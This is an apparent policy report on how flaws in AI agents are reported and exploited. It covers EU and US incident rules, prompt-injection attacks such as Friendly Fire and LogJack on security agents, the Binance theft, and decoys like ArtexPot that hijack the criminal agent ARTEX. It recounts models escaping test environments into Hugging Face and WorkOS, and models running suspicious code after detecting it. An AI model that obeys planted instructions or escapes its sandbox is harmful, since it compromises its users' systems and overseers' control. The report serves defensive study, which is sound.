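The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, its reporting duty began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must send an early warning to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The national team normally passes the warning to its counterparts in other countries, but can delay this on security grounds, for example during an embargo.

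PHP's developers published the PHP2Shell flaws on 21 October 2026, about six weeks after the duty began. A company whose firewalls contain PHP and are sold in the EU would have had to send the early warning within a day of learning that intruders were using one of the flaws against its product. But the act's preamble exempts flaws found in good-faith testing. SearchLeak would probably not have required a warning either, because Microsoft had no evidence of malicious use.

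This act mostly doesn't cover models offered only as an online service. However, it counts remote processing as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for the processing software and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The act could therefore cover the model behind a coding agent that users install, but probably not the model behind a chatbot that people use only through a website. Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, requires cloud providers to report significant incidents, but not unexploited flaws.

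From 11 December 2027, manufacturers covered by the Cyber Resilience Act must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports. These requirements could matter more to people who find flaws than the 24-hour deadline, because many AI companies have had no reporting channel.

The EU's AI Act covers models offered only online. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The accompanying voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for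 a death and 15 for other serious harm. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the act lets the European Commission enforce them from August 2026.

The Fable 5 jailbreak led to no known harm, so it would probably not have counted as a serious incident. A hijack that shut down a hospital's systems would count, but one that leaked a single firm's emails is harder to classify.

In the United States, the June executive order does not require anyone to report flaws in models. It does establish a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the White House (2026) launched in July as Gold Eagle. The clearinghouse collects and ranks flaws, coordinates scanning to avoid duplicate work, and helps distribute patches. Anthropic has promised to take part. Because the clearinghouse's job includes distributing patches, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, goes slightly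 too far in complaining that the order omits how flaws found by machines will reach defenders. But the order sets no deadline for telling a vendor about a flaw, and it is unclear whether Gold Eagle accepts reports of prompt injections or jailbreaks.

California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include unauthorised modification of a model's weights that results in death or injury. The law could apply if someone used an attack like Eclypsium's to give patients dangerous advice, but not to the demonstration itself. Federal efforts to override state AI laws make the law's future uncertain.

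| Rule | What triggers a report | First deadline | Covers a model offered only online? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Attackers exploit a flaw in a product | 24 hours | Usually only as part of a product, such as an installed app |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days under the code | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Yes |
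| US executive order of June 2026 | Nothing; participation is voluntary | None | Yes, if the developer agrees |

### Flaws that a government might keep

Governments also find flaws themselves, and their intelligence agencies may want to use them. The US government uses the *vulnerabilities equities process* to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Its charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosure unless there is a demonstrable, overriding interest in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes.

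An agency that finds a qualifying flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which informs the other participating agencies. Each of them can argue for disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. If they disagree, a board with members from departments such as Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and Treasury decides, by majority vote if necessary. The board weighs how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, whether the vendor could fix it and how valuable it is for intelligence. If the government keeps a flaw secret, the board reconsiders that decision every year.

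No public source settles whether this process covers flaws in AI models. The charter applies to newly discovered flaws in "information systems and technologies", which is broad enough to include a deployed model. A memory error in the software that serves the model would almost certainly qualify. It is less clear whether a prompt injection would, because the charter excludes some cases in which people misuse a product's available features. An agency could argue that an attacker who emails instructions to a model is only misusing its ability to follow instructions.

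The charter's criteria also work differently for models. Officials could treat the lack of a reliable patch as a reason to keep a flaw secret, even though users who knew about it could restrict what their agents can do.

CAISI, which is part of the US government, reported its attack on ChatGPT Agent to OpenAI at once, but an intelligence agency might not do the same. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a 2021 Stanford working paper, called for federal cybersecurity policies to explicitly address the vulnerabilities of AI systems. CSET's *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* also urged US agencies to clarify how AI security fits within their jurisdictions.

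The uncertainty affects CNAS's proposal because the NSA, which would help receive reports of jailbreaks, also runs the secretariat of the equities process and has its own uses for flaws. A finder can reduce the risk by telling the developer at the same time as the government, because the equities process covers only flaws that aren't publicly known, and under its charter a flaw counts as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it.

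## What do hijack flaws mean for defenders who use AI agents?

Security teams use AI agents to review outside code, investigate alerts and analyze suspected malware. An attacker may gain more by hijacking one of these agents than by hijacking an office assistant, because a security agent often holds credentials and can run commands. Its job also requires it to read material that attackers wrote, so a security team can't keep it away from such material the way a sales team can keep its assistant away from strangers' emails.

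### Why security work exposes an agent

Researchers have hidden instructions in several kinds of material that defenders' agents read. Crawford and McClure (2026), in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks*, studied instructions placed in programs' source code. These instructions reappear when an agent uses a *decompiler*, a tool that turns a finished program back into readable code. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) put hostile text in logs, the records of events that security staff search for signs of an intrusion. Outsiders can often write to a log without breaking in, because servers record some of what visitors send them.

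*LogJack* (2026) measured how often planted log entries hijack agents that read cloud logs to find and repair faults. It ran 32 attacks five times against each of eight models. Llama 3.3 70B carried out the attacker's instructions in 86% of attempts, GPT-4o in about 53% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Scanning the incoming logs did not work, because the attacks looked like ordinary entries. Checking the commands the agent was about to run worked better, because dangerous commands often have recognisable patterns. *LogJack* also notes that an agent that runs every command it reads in a log is dangerous even without an attacker.

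Hidden text addressed to AI is often harmless. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) found that the main use of such text on GitHub was by projects instructing their own agents. Others plant it to deter unwanted agents or trap hostile ones. A filter that treated every hidden instruction as an attack would therefore raise many false alarms.

Security tools handled hostile material long before AI agents existed. During a test at Anthropic in 2026, a Claude model uploaded malware to the public registry for Python code, because the test environment had internet access by mistake. Sophos reports that 15 legitimate systems downloaded the package in about an hour. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs and analyses new packages. The malware stole credentials from that company, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*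 (2026). An AI agent adds another risk, because planted text can make it run a program it was only supposed to inspect.

The damage depends on what the compromised machine can access. According to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026), a hostile helper program that a coding agent has started on a developer's computer can copy login keys, cloud credentials and the source code of other projects. On a server that builds software automatically, it may also reach the certificates that a firm uses to sign its products.

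### Friendly Fire

On 8 July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an independent research organisation, published *Friendly Fire*, an attack on agents that check outside code for security problems. They tested two command-line coding agents.

| Agent | Versions | Models | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code | 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198 and 2.1.199 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 | Auto-mode |
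| OpenAI's Codex | 0.142.4 | GPT-5.5 | Auto-review |

Claude Code and Codex each have a mode that lets an agent work for long periods without a person approving each step. In Claude Code, a classifier allows commands it classifies as safe and asks the user about the rest. Codex has a sandbox, and its default mode asks the user before the agent does anything outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that auto-review gives this decision to a second agent. The companies offer the two modes as safer alternatives to unrestricted access.

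Milanov and Khlaaf asked each agent to test the security of a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates. They had added a few files to the copy. The documentation recommended running a script as a routine security check, and the script started a malicious program. They had placed harmless source code next to the program so that the agent would think the program was compiled from it. Nothing in the library itself used the program.

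The agent read the documentation, examined the script and the program, judged both safe and ran them without asking the user. The attacker's program was then running on the machine that hosted the agent, so this was remote code execution. The documentation described a step that a careful reviewer might take anyway, and it contained no suspicious command. Claude Code had previously stopped a much cruder attempt, in which the maintainer of a testing tool called jqwik told agents to delete the tool's tests and code.

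AI Now's researchers wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, but it worked unchanged on the other three models. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to the official library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source, but both models ran the program anyway. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the code contained prompt injections, neither found any.

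Sonnet 4.6 resisted all 160 attempts in the *LogJack* tests, but a security team that chose the model for that score would still have been vulnerable to Friendly Fire.

The researchers say they repeated the attack "numerous times" with success but give no success rate. An attacker who compromised a popular library might not need a high rate, because many firms would review the same release.

### How the companies responded

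Milanov and Khlaaf told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack and offered to help reproduce it, although they considered it outside both companies' disclosure policies. They do not say how much notice they gave or whether either company replied. Neither company had responded to questions when ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*, and neither seems to have answered publicly since.

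OpenAI might have accepted the report. Since March, its Safety Bug Bounty had accepted agent hijacks that worked at least half the time, and a published success rate would have shown whether Friendly Fire qualified.

Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes how Elad Meged of Novee Security repeatedly extracted secrets from the version of Claude Code that runs automatically on GitHub. Anthropic paid him a bounty each time. Meged traced the flaws to the harness, where one step approved a command because it looked safe and a later step published the command's output by default. Each patch fixed the flaw he had reported, but he also learned from it where to look next. Google treated his finding in its coding agent, Gemini CLI, as a reason to change what the agent trusts.

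Friendly Fire is harder to patch in this way because it depends on the judgement of the model and of whatever approves its commands. The Hacker News (2026) said there was no patch to wait for.

The public copy of the attack replaces the malicious program with a harmless one. AI Now shares the malicious version only with AI labs and researchers who ask for it. This precaution probably doesn't hinder attackers much, because the brief includes the planted documentation in full and an attacker can supply other malware.

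### Should defenders stop using agents?

In its policy brief on the attack, the AI Now Institute concludes that agentic AI is unfit for safety-critical and national security work. It advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data if the agent can run code or reach sensitive systems, or if its output informs security decisions. It also considers human approval inadequate, because people stop paying attention when they have to approve a long series of commands.

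The results support part of this. One attack worked on four models from two companies, so a mistake in a single product is unlikely to be the cause. Newer models did not resist it, and two of them ran the program after detecting something wrong.

But this is a proof of concept that ends when the attacker's program first runs. Milanov and Khlaaf did not try to gain further privileges, escape from a sandbox or move to other machines. The Hacker News reported no known use by real attackers, and noted that the program ran directly on the host machine in the tested setup. So the experiment can't show that isolation would have failed.

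AI Now argues that sandboxes have flaws too, and cites two in Claude Code's sandbox. Codex's sandbox also had one, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026). These examples show that a sandbox is not a complete defence, but an attacker needs a second working flaw to escape one. The policy brief goes further than the evidence when it says that commonly used mitigations "will fail to protect against this attack".

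Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI accepts that a model update can't fix the weakness but rejects the conclusion about defensive AI. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he blames a common design in which one process reads untrusted data, can run commands and can access sensitive systems, with only a classifier as protection. He recommends separating these functions and controlling more strictly what the agent can do while it runs.

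Giving up AI also has drawbacks. AI Now calls claims about AI's offensive abilities unsubstantiated, but later in July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broken into Hugging Face. BTPM reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI models. The company then tried to get help from Anthropic's models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face might have noticed the intrusion without AI, but AI Now's advice would have discouraged using even a system that only reads records and raises alarms, because the system's output informs security decisions.

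The evidence better supports Mahammadli's narrower rule. AI Now's stricter advice makes more sense for a power station or a hospital, where one wrong command could injure people.

### The Binance theft

An internal AI tool played a part in the theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in October 2026. The FBI blamed a North Korean state-sponsored group, and North Korea rejected the accusation. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises Binance's initial report, published on 3 November.

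| Date in 2026 | What happened | Role of Binance's AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer on the wallet team installed tampered software. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned about the engineer's role and colleagues. | None |
| September | Attackers posing as recruiters got another engineer to run malware on a work computer. | None |
| 20 October | From that computer, the attackers took control of two more engineers' devices. | They used the tool to do this |
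| 29 October | With stolen credentials, they ran their own software inside Binance's systems and reached the service that authorises transfers. | None reported |

Binance refers to "compromised internal AI tooling" but has not publicly explained what the tool was for, which model it used or how the attackers controlled it. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* attributes the takeover to a flaw in the tool, but the statement it quotes from Binance doesn't mention one. The attackers may have hijacked an agent with planted instructions, exploited an ordinary software flaw, or used an employee's access to a tool that was working as designed. The theft therefore isn't a known case of prompt injection.

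More is known about what the tool helped the attackers reach. ITPro and The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) say the attackers took over the engineers' "wallets". The Block says they took control of the engineers' devices, which fits the later steps better. Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) adds that one of the devices belonged to the engineer whose computer Binance had replaced in June. On one of the two devices, the attackers found permission to deploy *containers*, packages of software that run on a company's servers. Nine days later, they used this permission to reach the transfer service.

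The AI tool thus connected a computer with limited access to one that led to the money. It was important to the attack, but no published account shows that it moved any funds itself. The attackers had prepared since June and might have found another way to reach those devices.

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, called the use of the victim's own AI tool a new aspect of the attack on Binance, because security experts more often discuss the AI that hackers might use. UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack* reports that he told the Jerusalem Post that the infected software installer, fake recruiter, malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad deployment permissions did not require a language model. The public record supports him and suggests that Binance could have reduced the damage without fixing the AI tool. If deploying software near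 the transfer service had required approval from someone outside the wallet team, the attackers might have needed more than control of the engineers' devices.

Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* notes that Binance's findings are preliminary. The company says it has closed the entry points but will keep some of its new protections private. The secrecy is understandable, but a firm with a similar tool still can't tell whether to switch it off.

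### What a notice to defenders should contain

An ordinary user mainly needs to know whether to install an update or stop using a feature. A security team also has to find out which of its agents are exposed and whether someone has already hijacked one, while continuing its regular work.

Affected configurations matter more than version numbers for a flaw like Friendly Fire. The Hacker News points out that the listed versions are only those the researchers tested, so other versions may be just as vulnerable. A useful notice would name the approval mode, the tools and permissions the agent needs, the kind of material that carries the attack, and whether a sandbox stops it.

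This information can go out of date quickly. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reports that users had to turn on Claude Code's auto-mode themselves in July, but that it has been the default since mid-August. In a small test, wunderwuzzi still hijacked it in most attempts. A firm that correctly judged itself safe in July could have become exposed when the default changed. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, which covers flaws in three companies' coding agents, warns that customers with similar settings may remain at risk even after a vendor's fix.

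*Signs of past compromise* show a team what to search for. For Friendly Fire, The Hacker News suggests looking for an agent that ran a script or program only because a documentation file told it to. A team can check this only if its harness records both the commands and what the agent read before running them. Some hijacks leave less evidence. The last of Meged's attacks on Claude Code leaked secrets without connecting to the attacker's server, changing a file or creating a log entry. When a search can't rule out a compromise, the notice should say so and advise affected teams to replace every credential the agent could reach.

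Such signs can be useful even after a hijack succeeds. At Binance, nine days passed between the misuse of the AI tool and the theft.

Interim restrictions should be narrow enough that people will follow them. A team that depends on agents can more easily turn off automatic approval when reviewing outside code than stop using agents altogether. Help Net Security reports that IT staff can set Claude Code's options centrally and prevent employees from changing them, so a large firm could apply a restriction quickly. The notice should also state which routes of attack the restriction leaves open.

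Notice before publication matters because defenders may have to open hostile files on the day an attack becomes public. AI Now's brief mentions warning the two developers but not the organisations that use their agents for security work. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could warn security companies, national response teams and operators of critical infrastructure a few days early.

Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, as the PHP embargo showed, so the early notice can give only the products, the settings and the restriction, and leave out the attack method. An attacker who saw a warning about automatic approval of outside code would learn little, because security specialists already give that warning. The same short notice should go to everyone soon afterwards, since small firms are unlikely to be on the early list.

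The Zero Day Initiative's notice about the Codex sandbox shows that a warning can be brief and still useful. According to the notice, an attacker can run code with the user's permissions if the user has Codex process a repository containing malicious JavaScript. The flaw was reported to OpenAI on 24 February 2026, about two months before the notice was published. The notice doesn't explain how to carry out the escape, but it gives readers enough information to keep Codex away from outside JavaScript for a while.

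### Limiting the damage while a flaw is unfixed

Suppose a software firm has an agent check every new release of the outside libraries it uses. The agent runs on the firm's build server with automatic approval, internet access and the keys for publishing the firm's products. An attacker compromises one library and adds files like those in Friendly Fire. The agent runs the attacker's program, which sends the keys to the attacker, who can then publish malware under the firm's name.

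The firm could instead give the agent a temporary *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that the firm would delete after each review. It would contain a copy of the library but no keys, and would have no internet connection. The part of the harness that communicates with the model would run outside it. The same files would hijack the agent just as easily, but the attacker's program would find only public code and have no direct way to send anything out. *The Friendly Fire Exploit* (2026), a practitioner's analysis, makes a similar argument about Codex's default sandbox, which blocks network access and prevents programs from writing outside the project's folder.

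The attacker could still use a separate flaw to escape from the virtual machine. It would be easier to make the agent report no problems, so that the firm installs the compromised library. One defence in *Poisoning the Watchtower* restricts the model's answer to "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious". This stops secrets from leaking through the text of the answer, but a hijacked agent can still choose the wrong label.

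The firm can reduce that risk by letting the agent block an update but never approve one. An update the agent judged malicious would be held until a person had looked at it, while one it judged benign would still go through the firm's conventional scanners and usual human review. A hijacked agent could still hide a problem it would otherwise have caught, or delay a harmless update, but it could not put the compromised library into the firm's products by itself.

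## Should flaws in attackers' AI agents be reported to their makers?

Attackers' AI agents, like defenders', have to read material that an opponent controls. In late November 2026, two security companies exploited this to run their own code inside ARTEX, an AI agent that criminals use to break into organisations. ARTEX also has lawful users, so anyone who finds a flaw in it has to decide whether to help fix it.

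### ARTEX

ARTEX is an open-source program for *penetration testing*, in which a company lets someone attack its systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. A developer who goes by Autumn-27 published it on GitHub on 26 July 2026. The operator gives ARTEX a target and a goal. A planner agent then breaks the goal into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with scanners, scripts and other tools. Microsoft says ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*.

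Criminals adopted ARTEX within weeks. On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about attacks, dating back to at least August, on organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a victim. In South Korea, attackers took the personal data of about 67,000 people from financial firms. The alert also describes a campaign against more than 2,250 customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, but according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*, this figure counts attempted sign-ins, not confirmed break-ins.

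Autumn-27 removed the code from GitHub on 8 October, the day after the security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to the South Korean attacks. The developer denied involvement and said the tool was only for authorised tests. By then other GitHub users had made more than 12,000 copies of the code, known as *forks*, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). Translated and renamed versions still circulate, including a commercial one called ARTEX PRO. In late November the security company Infrawatch counted more than 130 variants.

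ARTEX has no model of its own and calls outside models such as Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. The FBI found that attackers mostly use DeepSeek's Flash models, which are capable and cheap and show no observable guardrails when the operator describes an attack as a penetration test. The security company Check Point examined ten ARTEX installations whose operators had left their databases open to the internet. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that Check Point saw guardrails take effect only with Claude Opus 5.5, and that the operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models.

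Nobody knows how many ARTEX users are lawful. The scanning company Censys found 1,465 ARTEX consoles open to the internet, and 155 of those machines also ran another tool that it classes as a threat, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*. The other machines may or may not belong to authorised testers. At least one company, the developer-tools maker WorkOS, now uses ARTEX to test its own systems. It adopted ARTEX after a researcher was evaluating the agent and it escaped its test environment and broke into an internal WorkOS sales application.

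### ArtexPot

NebuSec, a security company in San Francisco, published its study of ARTEX on 28 November. It had built ArtexPot, a set of decoy web services that imitate a company's internal systems, code repositories and configuration files. @IT's *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた* describes three kinds of decoy. Some exploit a flaw in a tool that the agent uses to examine its target. Others contain files that run code when opened, so the agent can trigger the trap just by inspecting one. The rest offer something valuable, such as working credentials, that the agent can get only by running outside code. With this third kind, the agent recognised the danger but ran the code anyway.

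The researchers used an unmodified copy of ARTEX 0.3.15 with default settings and started fresh for each trial. They tried each of six decoys three times with each of two models, a DeepSeek Flash model and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A trial counted as a success only if four different test programs ran after NebuSec had gained access, so a brief signal from the agent's machine was not enough.

NebuSec succeeded in all 18 trials with DeepSeek and 15 of the 18 with GPT-5.6, or 33 of 36 overall. The fastest success took 27 seconds. The researchers then used what they had learned to build a seventh decoy, which worked within three minutes in all eight trials. They watched each of these trials for six to ten minutes, and no agent detected that it had been compromised.

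NebuSec tried direct prompt injection by planting eight sets of instructions in the decoys, and the agent downloaded seven of them but carried out none, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026). Eight attempts are too few to show that such attacks never work, since an attack with a 30% success rate would fail eight times in a row about 6% of the time.

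The 33 successes don't show how many real attackers ArtexPot would catch, because NebuSec chose the scenarios itself. DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 also had different tasks, so the results are not a fair comparison of the two models.

NebuSec also has a little evidence from outside the laboratory. It has run ArtexPot on its public website since 15 November, and on 30 November it recorded five sessions in which its code ran on a visitor's system, two from ARTEX and three from an attack framework it could not identify. These sessions had only ordinary permissions, not the *root* access (full control) that NebuSec had gained in the laboratory. NebuSec could not tell what the visiting agents had done to trigger the code. The sessions came two days after the study appeared, so some of the visitors may have been curious researchers.

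### Baldur's test

The Danish consultancy Baldur Security published its own test on the same day as NebuSec. In *ARTEX, go hack yourself*, Joensen (2026) describes aiming ARTEX, running the model GLM-5.3, at Baldur's website. He first got the agent to mistake its own machine for part of the target, so it wasted effort attacking itself.

Joensen then planted misleading content that gave the agent a reason to run a script from a server he controlled. The model examined the script, treated it as a possible trap and refused to run it. He changed the server's replies so that running the script looked like ordinary troubleshooting, and the agent eventually ran it. This let him run commands in the agent's environment.

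Joensen calls this prompt injection, and it worked where NebuSec's direct instructions had failed. That may be because Joensen built up a false situation over several exchanges instead of just giving an order. The choice of model may also have mattered. Baldur documented only one run, with one model, and did not confirm that it had root access.

### The shared weakness

Both attacks gave the researchers access to much more than a single task. ARTEX's control panel, its workers and every command they run share one container. In the version NebuSec tested, everything in the container runs as root. The container holds the operator's keys for the AI model, the database password and the key that signs logins to the control panel. Nothing restricts its outgoing connections. Code that runs on one worker can therefore read the operator's secrets and send them out.

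The workers also don't warn each other in time. In one of NebuSec's trials, a worker recorded that a file was dangerous, and another worker then opened the same file. ARTEX sometimes reported the break-in to its own system as a flaw in the target.

A third team, Café Security Research, found the design problem just by reading the code. ARTEX skips an approval step for every agent, and its limits on what the agents may attack apply to its own records but not to the commands they run. None of the teams showed a way to break out of the container into the computer running it, although an intruder would hardly need one to steal the operator's keys.

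NebuSec recommends running the agent in a disposable environment with no keys and little network access, the same remedy as for a defender's agent. Anyone who maintains a copy of ARTEX, including a criminal, can follow that advice.

### Report, withhold or publish

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a product's users deserve protection, and some of ARTEX's users do. A penetration tester's container may hold a client's passwords and a list of flaws that the client has not fixed. A criminal who has already taken over the client's website could plant a trap there and steal both. Fixing ARTEX would help protect the tester and the client, but it would also protect the people who robbed the South Korean firms.

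A private report might not reach many users of either kind. UA.News' *Over 800 exposed Artex systems found online* reports that ARTEX's developers announced a switch to closed distribution for paying customers, while TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* says there would be no further releases. In either case, a fix from Autumn-27 would not update the copies already online. The maintainers of those copies are scattered and often anonymous, and some may be criminals, so contacting all of them would in effect publish the flaw.

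Secrecy would keep the criminals vulnerable for longer, but probably not for very long, because others may find the same flaws. NebuSec and Baldur published on the same day without citing each other, and Café Security needed only the source code, which thousands of people have.

Most defenders also could not lawfully exploit a flaw that is kept secret. A bank usually has no right to take over an attacker's agent, even if it knows how. Police with a warrant or an intelligence agency might have that right, and the intelligence agency could keep the flaw for its own use. Secrecy therefore mainly benefits government agencies, while lawful testers are at risk without knowing it.

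Publishing a flaw alerts professional testers and attackers at the same time, but they may not react equally fast. A professional tester has a duty to protect clients' data and can isolate the agent the same day. A careful attacker can do the same, but many attackers are careless. Ten operators left their databases exposed, and Check Point was able to read them. TechRadar reports that the attackers in South Korea left their prompts and session histories in public folders. Attackers this careless may run an unrepaired copy for months.

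| Choice | Effect on lawful testers | Effect on criminals | Effect on defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell only ARTEX's author | Paying customers might get a fix; users of copies would not | The same | Little change at first |
| Tell nobody | They remain at risk without knowing it | They remain vulnerable until someone else finds the flaw | Few may lawfully exploit the flaw |
| Publish the weakness and the remedy | They can isolate their agents at once | Careful operators can do the same | The advantage shrinks gradually |
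| Also publish working traps | They can test their own setup, but face more attacks | They can protect themselves, and set traps for lawful testers | They can study the traps, but attackers learn to recognise them |

For ARTEX, the best choice seems to be publishing the weakness and the remedy but withholding working traps. A tester doesn't need a trap to understand that the agent should not share a container with clients' passwords. But a tool sold only to criminals has no lawful users to protect, so someone who finds a flaw in one could reasonably tell only the police.

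### What the finders did

NebuSec and Baldur both went further than that. NebuSec released ArtexPot as open-source software for research and demonstration, and Joensen's article includes the text and code he used. Neither company appears to have told Autumn-27 privately first. But Joensen named Strix, another open-source tool, as one that isolates its agents properly, so lawful testers can switch to it without waiting for someone to fix ARTEX.

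NebuSec handled one flaw differently, reporting it to the maintainer of git-dumper on 28 November. ARTEX uses git-dumper, a separate tool, to reconstruct a code repository when a website has exposed its files. The tool removes dangerous settings from what it downloads, but NebuSec found a way past this protection. A decoy using this bypass worked in all six of its trials, with both models.

This was an ordinary flaw in a component that people also use without ARTEX. The component had a maintainer to notify and the flaw was specific enough to fix, so the usual reasons for reporting applied, even though a fix would also disable one of NebuSec's own decoys. The timing is harder to defend, because NebuSec published its study the same day it reported the flaw, which seems to have left the maintainer no time to prepare a fix.

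### From Mantis to passive decoys

Researchers proposed turning prompt injection against attackers well before ARTEX existed. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presented Mantis, a set of decoy services that send hidden instructions to an agent when it exploits them. In passive mode, these instructions lead the agent through an endless series of fake folders, which wastes its time and its operator's money. In active mode, they get the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine.

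Mantis was more than 95% effective in tests against agents using models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kornaropoulos said in Dark Reading's *AI About-Face* that a model keeps trying to take the target as long as success seems close. The tests took place in isolated environments. The paper warned that attackers could sandbox their agents and that hacking back raises legal and ethical problems.

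Two years later, Pasquini is working on methods that need no injection. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) observe that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist planted instructions. Their decoys identify the attacker's model and harness from the agent's behavior. For example, a decoy may require a written record of a change before it releases fake credentials, and the agent's choice of words gives a clue to its model. Other decoys test how the harness handles delays and hides passwords. The method picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, and the right harness out of four in 92% of runs.

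Passive decoys can also protect the target directly. Roh, Ryu and colleagues tested this against ARTEX, running a DeepSeek model, in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026). Before any attack, an AI defender plans fake pages and credentials suited to the application. When a visitor uses one of them or sends an obvious attack to a likely weak point, a router diverts that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

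On 40 tasks involving critical web flaws, ARTEX compromised 20 of the real applications without this defence and none with it, although only 31 of the protected runs were valid. On 20 new tasks, the defence reduced the number of compromised applications from 15 to zero. In about half of the protected runs, ARTEX's attack still succeeded, but against the copy instead of the real application.

Routing was easier in the experiment than it would be on the internet, because the router could always identify the attacker's requests. A real attacker who changed identity would start again as an unknown visitor, and some requests might reach the real application before the router reacted.

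This defence does not rely on any flaw in ARTEX and would work just as well if every operator isolated the agent, so reporting a flaw does not weaken it. The defence is less effective if attackers know what the decoys look like. Pasquini and Reworr's paper cites *Rouxii* (2026), an AI penetration tester that recognised open-source decoys in 97% of cases when its instructions included specific clues, compared with 19% without them. Attackers could draw such clues from a published set of decoys like ArtexPot.

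Defenders can also send messages to the attacker's model without running anything on the attacker's computer. Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks* describes a case from a Cloud Security Alliance briefing in which an incident responder changed a server's replies to tell the model that its activity was unauthorised, which paused the campaign for roughly 18 hours. This countermeasure is unusually easy to justify because the message was true.

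### The law on hacking back

A defender may generally deceive an intruder on the defender's own server, but running code on the intruder's machine is legally dangerous. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. It exempts authorised police and intelligence work but not private victims. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allowed companies to take defensive measures on their own systems, but not measures that gave them unauthorised access to someone else's. Congress did not pass the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, a bill introduced in 2017 and again in 2019 that would have permitted some private hacking back. Britain's Computer Misuse Act also makes unauthorised access a crime.

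A defender could argue that the attacker's agent chose to download and run the file. That argument is more plausible if the file only signals that somebody has opened it than if it contains code that lets the defender give commands.

NebuSec and Baldur avoided the problem in their laboratory tests by attacking their own copies of ARTEX. NebuSec's public decoy is legally riskier because its code ran on strangers' systems. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) reports that NebuSec designed the decoy to collect basic information and disconnect without keeping access, and that the company warns that unauthorised hacking back is illegal in many jurisdictions. The decoy's limits reduce the possible harm but may not make the access lawful.

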